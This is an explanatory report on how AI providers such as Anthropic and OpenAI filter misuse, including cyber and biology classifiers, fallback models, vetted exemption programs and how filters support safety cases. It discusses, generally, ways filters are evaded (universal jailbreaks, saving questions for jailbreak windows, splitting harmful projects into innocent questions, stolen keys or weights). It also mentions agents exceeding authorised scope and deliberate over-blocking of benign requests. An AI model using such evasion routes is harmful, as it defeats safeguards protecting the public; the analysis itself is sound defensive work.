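When a filter of this kind blocks a request, a less capable model often answers instead. Requests that trigger Fable 5's biology classifier go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less useful to someone with bad intentions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic described the system in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The safety of this arrangement depends on how much more dangerous the stronger model's answer would have been.

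Anthropic's test scores give a rough idea of the gap for its newest models. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but is available only to vetted customers. On CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, Mythos scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a protein design test, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 82.6%.

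These small gaps are a poor measure of risk, because the few tasks that only the stronger model can complete may be the most dangerous ones. Opus 5.5 also has its own filters when customers use it, and Anthropic does not publish which model handles which blocked request. Still, outsiders have little other evidence of how much protection the fallback gives.

Anthropic made a similar comparison after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filter. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest model. By the same reasoning, blocking those requests would have prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model.

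### Four bands of cyber use

Security work is hard to filter because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four bands of activity:

| Band | Example | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, or breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses | Block for now |
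| Low-risk dual use | Finding a software flaw that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Installing security patches | Allow |

Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited band if it helps attackers far more than defenders, is plainly criminal, or could cause very great harm. The band also includes things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether a program can evade antivirus software. Anthropic accepts this restriction on defenders because the same techniques are common in real attacks.

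In the high-risk band, however, a better classifier would not solve the problem, because a penetration tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request. Its legitimacy depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't determine either from the text. Anthropic says it expects to block work in this band on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

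For finding vulnerabilities, the boundary also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, and it treats easier ones as low-risk. As competitors improve, a request that was blocked can therefore become low-risk. Customers cannot change this filter, but Anthropic can and probably must keep updating it, because a classifier trained on last year's standard of difficulty would block work that any attacker could do with another model.

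Cheating in games, automated ticket buying and scams that involve no malware fall outside these four bands. The cyber classifiers are not designed to catch them, although Anthropic blocks some such requests with other classifiers. A bank that worries mostly about fraud would need to check those other classifiers separately.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It calls these requests the safety margin. For example, it would set the threshold low enough to block the nurse's question about a fatal dose. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers much larger than in any earlier launch.

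The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If someone finds a wording that slightly lowers the classifier's harm scores, a wide margin may mean that only requests that were probably harmless get through, because clearly harmful ones still score above the threshold. The margin does not stop a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests.

Anthropic shows the width of the margin in diagrams, without numbers, but its biology filter gives some sense of scale. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and block, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It retrained the classifier on new examples produced from those rules.

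In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the change had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Most of the removed blocks were presumably false positives. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish how many of these requests the classifier missed before and after the change. The 85% figure therefore measures how much easier the model became to use, and is little evidence of whether the filter became weaker against a determined attacker.

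The margin also varies between models. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block penetration testing, writing exploits, and looking for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code is not available. A security team may therefore find Opus 5 more useful than Fable 5, even though it is less capable.

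### Who can get an exemption from Anthropic

When Anthropic introduced the weapons filters in 2025, it offered targeted exemptions to organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It kept monitoring these organisations and reserved the right to turn the filters back on.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has since turned this into a formal program with three tiers. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

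| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
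| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. An individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. A penetration testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Small firms without such evidence can apply if they have been registered for a year, advertise their testing services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted report, contract document or client reference.

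Anthropic also sets security requirements for exempted customers, because anyone who stole one of their API keys would get the same relaxed filter. Under Defense Access, customers must use multi-factor authentication and replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will not be able to use long-lived keys. Organisations in the higher tiers must also carry out background checks and control which outside networks their systems can reach.

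An exemption relaxes the cyber filter, but some limits remain. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic warns approved customers that the classifiers may still block some permitted work.

This program is open to many customers whom Microsoft's process for modified filters would exclude. Microsoft turned down Bell's startup because no account team managed it, whereas an independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access. But Anthropic has its own grounds for refusal. It said in October 2026 that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes.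 It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to give it access.

The list of work that needs an exemption does not fully match the four bands. Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) as benign and says Fable 5's classifiers should allow it. But in October it warned users of its generally available models that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and it now includes such analysis in Defense Access. Fable 5's list may not describe the newer models. Security teams therefore have reason to test their own tasks before relying on the published categories.

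By default, exempted customers may use the program only for their own organisation's security. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs a second approval for each service. Its staff can then run the model and give the client a finished report. After early October, Anthropic also started accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products in which the firm's customers write the prompts are still not eligible. If they were, Anthropic would have vetted the firm but not the people using the model.

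The program covers Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models but not Fable or Haiku. The cyber filter on Opus 5.5 is therefore approval-gated, while the one on Fable 5.2 is fixed for everyone. A customer who needs Fable's abilities for restricted work applies for Mythos instead. Biologists can apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers the same models. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse.

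Anthropic can truthfully say that no customer can switch off Fable's filter, although some customers use the same model with fewer safeguards through Mythos. Anthropic can cite the filter to argue that Fable is safe to offer to the public, but for Mythos it has to rely on vetting, monitoring and the customers' security.

### How OpenAI restricts accounts and end users

OpenAI rates its models under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to decide which need extra protection. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Models with either rating get additional automated safeguards on its API. GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model, was the first to reach Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

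For most customers, these safeguards work on patterns of activity. OpenAI looks for signs of suspicious cyber activity in a customer's traffic and temporarily revokes access to the model if they exceed a threshold. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". If the customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one user instead of the whole organisation, after human review and warnings. A customer that thinks a suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

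OpenAI applies an extra check to customers with zero data retention, whose requests and answers it does not store. It may block a single suspicious request from them, even while the answer is streaming. OpenAI does not explain why it treats these customers differently, but it probably needs to act at once because it cannot later review text it has not kept. These customers may therefore see more individual requests blocked.

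OpenAI follows different steps for suspected biological or chemical misuse. It may first delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees none of it. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's identifier completely. It says it currently cannot unblock individual identifiers, so a mistaken block is hard to correct. It also asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so this safeguard depends partly on how carefully each business checks its users.

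Blocks also interrupt automated work. Before Astra's general release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, including tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but through the API the task stops. An agent left running overnight could therefore stop hours before anyone notices.

OpenAI's customers can choose whether to send safety identifiers and can apply for different data retention or trusted access. OpenAI describes no setting that lets them change the suspicion thresholds or turn off the checks.

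OpenAI's published rules better support the claim that it interrupts repeated misuse than the claim that it blocks every dangerous answer. That limitation may matter less than it seems for weapons, if Anthropic is right that a weapons project requires long and repeated help, but one working exploit may be enough for a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes additional protection against cyberattacks. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

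### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's exemption program for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to their work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. They can use it to look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware and check that patches work. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, provides models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers penetration testing and demonstrations of how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

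OpenAI says only Red customers can get reduced refusals on GPT-6.1 Terra, and even after approval they must ask for them in each API request. If their software leaves the setting out, the standard safeguards apply, so a programming mistake is less likely to relax the filter by accident. Anthropic instead has administrators turn on the exemption for a whole workspace, so it urges them to add only people who need it.

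OpenAI judges applicants on their identity, the risks, their intended use and their ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last could favour well-known security companies over small ones, although OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives each criterion.

OpenAI says it generally does not let organisations with managed workspaces extend their trusted access to customers or other third parties. Approved partners are an exception and can build the cyber models into security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

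Exempted customers also take on more responsibility. OpenAI checks who may use the model, but it does not set the limits of a penetration test or configure the customer's tools. It tells customers to compare every sensitive action an agent proposes with what the system's owner has authorised, and to stop the agent if nobody can review it. Otherwise an agent with permission to test one server might move on to someone else's.

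### Amazon Bedrock and models sold through other clouds

Bedrock is Amazon's service for using models from several developers. Customers can create and configure filters, called Guardrails, for their own applications. Guardrails can help a bank or a school control its chatbot, but Amazon could not cite them as evidence about customers who leave them off. Amazon also runs a separate automated system to detect signs of misuse, which customers do not configure.

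Amazon's abuse detection also affects who can get an exemption from Anthropic's filters. Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review automated safety flags on exempted customers' traffic, which Bedrock does not yet support. For now, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules can join the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic plans to admit others through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

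Amazon customers can buy Claude through Bedrock, where AWS operates the systems that run the model, or through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic operates them and AWS handles login and billing (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*). Customers of Claude Platform on AWS can apply to all three tiers without Bedrock's extra condition, so two companies using the same model through the same cloud provider may have different chances of an exemption.

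Anthropic decides who gets a cyber exemption for Claude, whichever cloud sells it. The customer links its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and applies there. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the customer must also allow Google to share data with Anthropic, separately for each model and region it uses. Microsoft's separate form for modified guardrails applies to Microsoft's own filters.

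Anthropic said in 2025 that its real-time classifiers and access controls were consistent across other companies' platforms, though its later monitoring differed in some technical details. After a block, switching to a fallback model is automatic only on Anthropic's own API and the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. On other platforms, the customer's software must make the switch. Anthropic also says the availability of classifier refusals depends on the model and the API, so the 2025 statement may not cover every current combination.

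The position is less clear for OpenAI's models. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through Azure and Bedrock as well as its own API, as it announced in *GPT-6 Astra*. Its cybersecurity rules describe the checks on its own API but do not specify whether the same checks run on Azure or Bedrock. Daybreak Blue approval covers only a named model and product, so a customer cannot assume that it applies on another cloud. Microsoft's standard filters on Azure have no cyber category, so they cannot substitute for OpenAI's checks. A company that buys Astra on Azure for its security team would need to ask both OpenAI and Microsoft which cyber checks apply and who can relax them.

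## What an always-on filter lets a provider claim

A provider that tells the public "no customer can switch this filter off" is describing a setting. To argue that its model is safe to offer, it also needs evidence of how that setting affects harm, which settings documents do not contain.

Providers have needed this argument only since about 2025. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that a company can show either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until mid-2025, AI companies said their models lacked such abilities. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology, so their case for selling those models began to depend on filters and other safeguards.

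### Coverage, detection and outcome

The weakest useful claim a provider can make is coverage, meaning that every call goes through the filter. A provider can support this from its own logs by checking that each model answer has a matching filter verdict. It also needs a complete list of the ways to reach the model, because a filter on the main API does not protect a copy that another cloud runs. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it will keep an inventory of its deployed models and check whether filters, access controls and monitoring remain available for each. A coverage claim fails if calls go through while the filter is down, as they do on Azure, or if the list omits a route. Even a true coverage claim does not show that the filter works, since a classifier that approved everything would also process every call.

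A detection claim is stronger because it says that the filter stops a stated share of a stated harm. The percentage means very little unless the provider also identifies the test set. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test and 100% of the material from Anthropic's own trial of planning an attack. Anthropic had not expected to block all of the public sets, because they leave out the most dangerous questions.

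The size of the test set also limits the claim. If a filter stops every one of *n* test requests, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the filter's miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim that a filter stops 99.5% of some harm, a provider would need about 600 test requests with no misses, and those requests would have to resemble what real attackers send.

Attackers can also try again. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If it stops 99.5%, the chance is still almost 10%. Detection claims most often fail because the provider measures the rate on fixed questions, while attackers keep rewording theirs.

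An outcome claim, the strongest of the three, is that the risk from misuse stays below a stated level, such as a number of expected deaths a year. To support it, the provider needs evidence about how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist, how much the model would help them and what they would do without it. Most of that evidence is not about the filter, so the claim can be false even if the filter performs exactly as measured.

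The outcome claim can also be true without a filter, if the model is too weak to help anyone much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument an inability safety case. A provider needs the filter to support its outcome claim only once it can no longer make that argument.

### Which conditions a fixed filter removes

Engineers who verify large systems often check one component at a time, using an assume-guarantee contract. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) writes such a contract as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ C ⟨⟨G⟩⟩, which means that component C must satisfy the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. In that paper's version, C may rely on A at every moment and must deliver G at every moment.

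The paper gives a deliberately unrealistic example from a small protocol for agreeing on transactions. Under the assumption that no participant ever aborts, one can prove that the component keeps the participants consistent. The proof is valid, but it doesn't help in a real system where participants do abort. The component may still behave well when the assumption is false, but nobody has shown that it will.

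For a content filter, G might be "stops 95% of requests for help with biological weapons". If customers can disable the filter, A has to include "the customer keeps the filter on". An attacker can make that false by opening an account and changing the setting. A fixed filter removes this condition from A, and it removes no other. At least five remain:

- **Sound credentials.** API keys, including those of exempted customers, stay with the customers who own them.
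- **Unstolen weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's filter.
- **Vetted exemptions.** Customers with a relaxed filter are who they say they are and do what they told the provider they would do.
- **No equivalent model elsewhere.** If an attacker can get the same help from another company's unfiltered model, the filter stops the request but not the harm.
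- **Visible harm.** The text that the filter checks contains some sign of the harm. A project that an attacker splits into innocent-looking questions may not show any.

The condition that no rival sells an unfiltered model matters only for claims about outcomes, because a filter can detect 95% of harmful requests even if one does. The condition that harm is visible matters for claims about detection too.

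Writing the conditions down helps most when one of them changes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns commitments by AI agents, ties contracts to an assurance case so that people can trace a changed condition, such as a payment provider's new access policy, to every contract that depends on it. An AI provider that widened its exemption program could use the same method to find each safety claim that relied on the old rules.

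The method has a gap for content filters because a classifier can guarantee only a detection rate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says engineers still need stronger theories for combining contracts when perception is probabilistic. Providers would also find it very useful to replace a model and re-establish only the evidence that the change affects, but the paper treats this as a research goal. For now, a provider that upgrades its model or classifier cannot assume that its earlier detection rate still holds.

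### What a provider can say when customers choose the threshold

If customers can adjust a filter, the provider can claim only the protection given by the weakest setting they may choose. Microsoft can claim that Azure's standard deployments block text the classifier rates as high severity for every customer without an exemption. Google can claim nothing for Gemini's adjustable categories, because any customer can leave them off, but it can still make claims about its fixed filters.

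Even if most customers keep a stricter setting, that does little to stop someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because they will look for or create an account where the filter is weakest. Averages across customers are more informative about harms to ordinary users who never chose the setting, such as teenagers who might see hateful text in a homework app. For those harms, a provider could reasonably report what share of its traffic runs under each threshold.

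A customer can claim more about its own product than the provider can about the whole service. For example, a school that sets Gemini's harassment filter to the strictest threshold can claim that the filter covers its app, provided the school controls the setting and has checked that the filter runs.

### How exemptions limit the whole system

Suppose customers send 10,000 harmful requests in a year, and 2% of them come from accounts exempt from blocking. Those 200 requests all get through. If the filter stops 95% of the other 9,800, another 490 get through, for a total of 690.

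| Share the filter stops | Pass through the filter | Pass from exempted accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 490 | 200 | 690 |
| 99.5% | 49 | 200 | 249 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The fraction that passes is *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*), where *e* is the exempted share and *d* is the share of the rest that the filter stops. Raising *d* from 95% to 99.5% cuts the filter's misses by 90% but cuts the total that passes by only 64%. Exempted accounts then make up 80% of what passes, up from 29%. Improving the classifier further cannot bring the total below 200, because that many come from exempted accounts.

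The 2% is invented. A provider that vets carefully might have a much smaller share, but one request from an exempted laboratory could be more dangerous than a hundred from people who don't know how to use the answer. The example shows that a detection rate measured on ordinary accounts does not describe the whole service.

Anthropic's policy for its Level 3 precautions accounts for this by requiring the company to show that other controls on exempted customers, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, give equivalent assurance. In the example, controls equivalent to a 99.5% filter would stop 199 of the 200 exempted requests, and only 50 harmful requests in total would succeed. Anthropic's 2025 report does not quantify how effective these controls are, but says that vetting and monitoring create significant obstacles and make abuse of an exemption unlikely.

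### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

A harmful exchange usually has to get past several layers, including the input filter, the model's training to refuse and the output filter. If the input and output filters each miss 5% of harmful exchanges, multiplying the two rates gives the share that both miss (0.25%, or 25 in 10,000) only if their misses are independent.

That calculation is correct only if the filters fail independently. The general rule is:

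P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests use a technique that always defeats both filters. Each filter still misses 5% overall, so each must miss about 4% of the other 9,900. If those misses are independent, both filters miss about 16 of the 9,900 plus the first 100, for a total of about 116. That is more than four times the 25 estimated by multiplying the two miss rates. If the two filters always missed the same requests, the total would be 500.

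Attackers have good reason to look for weaknesses that layers share. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets past both the model's safeguards and the classifiers around it. Developers can also create shared weaknesses by accident. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the hypothetical developer adds known jailbreaks to the training data of both its model and its classifiers. This is sensible, but a technique missing from that data would be new to both the model and the classifiers.

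A provider can measure the joint miss rate directly by attacking all the layers together, so it doesn't have to guess how much their misses depend on each other. *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing safeguards both separately and in combination. Separate tests show which part is weak, while combined tests can reveal vulnerabilities that arise from parts that each work correctly on their own.

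### A safety case that ends in a number

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, shows how a developer might reach an outcome claim. Its imaginary developer has a model that could seriously help a novice, meaning someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm. The developer divides its main claim, that the safeguarded model does not raise risk above a threshold *T*, into three smaller ones:

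1. The model can raise the risk above *T* only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the model will not raise the risk above *T* along that path.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

An always-on filter matters most to claim 3. The paper supports that claim with the developer's own commitments and a judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgment would be wrong if customers could turn the filter off, because an attacker could become a customer.

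For claim 2, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards. It gives them a set of harmful requests and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. It then plots how many requests each person fulfilled against the hours they spent. Banning their accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their hours. A separate red team measures how long a ban would delay an attacker by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

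An "uplift model" converts those hours into risk:

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if the developer had not released it.

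In the formula, safeguards slow attackers down. An attacker who makes *r* requests at *Q* a day needs *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack takes 30 days, at 10 requests a day for 300 requests, and then has a 10% chance of success. There are 20 attempts a year. Half of the attackers would persist for 30 days, but only 5% for 90. Without safeguards, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one every ten years.

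To make this kind of outcome claim, the provider needs to know how long it takes to get past the filter and how patient attackers are. The calculation does not use the filter's miss rate. A filter could block 99% of plainly worded requests and still delay an attacker by only a day if the attacker could find a universal jailbreak in that time and reuse it for every later request.

In the model, the developer's claim also depends on other companies' products. If a rival releases an equally capable AI model without a filter, novices become more likely to succeed without the developer's model. The measured uplift then falls, which makes the developer's claim easier to defend even though the world is no safer.

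#### Responding to new jailbreaks

After release, far more people try to bypass the safeguards than any red team could include, and some share what they find. The developer therefore keeps testing throughout deployment, including with jailbreaks it buys on black markets, and commits to correcting problems within one month. To correct them, it can strengthen its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

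Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating many deployments in which every safeguard suddenly stops working. Risk then rises quickly and levels off at a higher level. With the paper's example settings, risk still takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to finish their projects. So a provider whose filter sometimes fails can defend an outcome claim, as long as it notices the failure and acts before attackers can finish.

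Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month limit is arbitrary. Some of the model's assumptions are false, for example that attackers would ask the same questions in the same order whether or not safeguards slowed them down. Clymer and colleagues say developers can compensate with cautious estimates, though too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A more serious limitation is that developers have no time to react if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and the paper leaves such cases as an open question. The method therefore suits long weapons projects better than cyberattacks.

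*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, co-written by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, presents an argument based on safeguards as one possible approach. A developer might instead argue that its model lacks the relevant abilities, or that society has become harder to attack, for example because operators have secured their infrastructure.

### Anthropic's argument for its weapons filters

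Anthropic made a real argument of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic set no numerical threshold, because it saw no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals make and use such weapons, and to put significant obstacles in their way.

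This falls short of an outcome claim as defined above, because it states no level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges that one could read its policy more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm or safeguards that never fail. It rejects those readings as disproportionate. The milder reading may be reasonable, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard for checking whether the safeguards are good enough.

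The argument assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and is working on one of the weapons that the filters cover. Anthropic then considers seven ways such an attacker might get sustained help:

| How the attacker gets help | What has to fail |
|---|---|
| Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Detection |
| Finds a private universal jailbreak | Detection |
| Buys or otherwise obtains someone else's private jailbreak | Detection |
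| Gets an exemption, or steals an exempted customer's key | Vetting or credentials |
| Steals the model's weights | Security of the weights |
| Uses a copy that another thief has made available | Security of the weights |
| Asks apparently harmless questions that add up to useful help | Visible harm |

Anthropic considers publicly known jailbreaks the most important threat and the other six unlikely. The table covers four of the five conditions that remain after a provider makes a filter fixed, leaving out the availability of an equivalent model elsewhere. Anthropic measures added harm against a world where attackers have only the kinds of tools available in 2023, so the comparison excludes rivals' newer models. This is stricter than comparing Opus 4 with other models on the market, because Anthropic cannot excuse a weak filter by pointing to a competitor. It also means the argument does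 not predict how much harm the filter prevents in practice.

The argument allows for a filter that sometimes fails. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. The safeguards would still disrupt a project that needed steady advice for months, but an attacker could save up questions and ask them all when a jailbreak appeared. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model, and says it cannot judge confidently how likely this is.

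Anthropic provisionally excluded short interactions from its main analysis, although it believes the filters also reduce the risk from them. Its protection is also weaker against weapons it did not focus on. If the output classifiers go down and harmful answers get through, Anthropic considers this somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

Anthropic's repair plans are similar to those of Clymer's imaginary developer. Anthropic says it can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix. If circumstances change enough to weaken the argument, a named officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The slowest repairs could take longer than that, so Anthropic would have to decide whether to restrict the model in the meantime. It lists possible responses but does not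 commit to any of them.

The published report is redacted. Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models and its account of how the safeguards meet the standard on other companies' platforms. Although secrecy about weapons is easy to justify, it means readers can check the argument's logic but not some of the facts it relies on most.

### What governments ask for, and what OpenAI has adopted

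The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In the first step, the developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes, much like the assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract. The institute recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

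The institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful answers, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. A fixed filter is a system safeguard, and identity checks are access safeguards. The principles do not cover theft of model weights, so a provider that follows all five steps still needs a separate argument about security.

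The EU asks for something closer to an outcome claim. The safety chapter of its code of practice covers models with "systemic risk". Providers that sign the code commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using mitigations that keep the risk acceptable, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must reduce any unacceptable risk before going further.

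Because signatories specify the criteria themselves, two companies could sell similar models with similar filters and reach different conclusions. But they cannot keep their reasoning entirely private. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*, by the law firm BCLP, says each signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on its model's safety and security before placing the model on the market. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also stresses continuously assessing whether mitigations work, and says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. A provider could therefore keep its filter always on and still fall short of what the code expects.

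On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it described its safeguards for each stage from training to public release, including isolated computing environments, monitoring and blocking.

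EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI's models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI also said that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. For research models, it stops all output if its central control system becomes unavailable. A strict coverage claim would need this fail-closed behaviour, but OpenAI did not say that its public API works the same way.

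These reviews cover much more than filters, including whether a model might escape its test environment. OpenAI can use them to formally examine a claim about API misuse, but the claim would still have to match what its safeguards do. For most customers, those safeguards act on repeated suspicious activity.

### Whether a filter that ignores context can support a claim about an application

The British Ministry of Defence, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defines a safety case as covering "a given application in a given environment". An API filter usually has no information about either. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that one model can support many systems with different risks. On this view, the provider cannot use its filter to show that any particular application is safe.

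The *NIST RFC Response* from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives a related reason to look beyond the model. It argues that many of the most effective defences against misuse belong where attackers would use the AI's output. For example, an email service can look for signs of fraud across thousands of messages, while the AI provider may have seen only a request for a polite letter.

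The objection is right about claims such as "this hospital's assistant is safe". But the provider can make the narrower claim that the filter stops most attempts to get help with certain weapons, whichever app sends the request. It can claim this for every app because the harm hardly depends on the app. For example, a bank's chat assistant, a school's maths tutor and a game have no need for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen.

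Customers can then use the provider's guarantee in their own safety arguments. The school would treat the weapons filter as an assumption and add its own evidence about bullying, wrong answers and what teachers check, which it would need with or without the filter. The EU code divides responsibility similarly, since its safety chapter applies to model providers and not to AI systems built with their models.

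The reply is much weaker where the harm depends on who is asking, as it does with penetration testing. The provider then has to either block legitimate work or exempt some customers. If it exempts them, its claim once again depends on how they behave.

A filter can make an application less safe. If it blocks a question from a poison control centre's assistant about the fatal dose of a drug, the delay could harm a patient. The provider may count that block as part of its safety margin, and only the centre can know whether it caused harm.

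## What controlled tests show about how well the filters work

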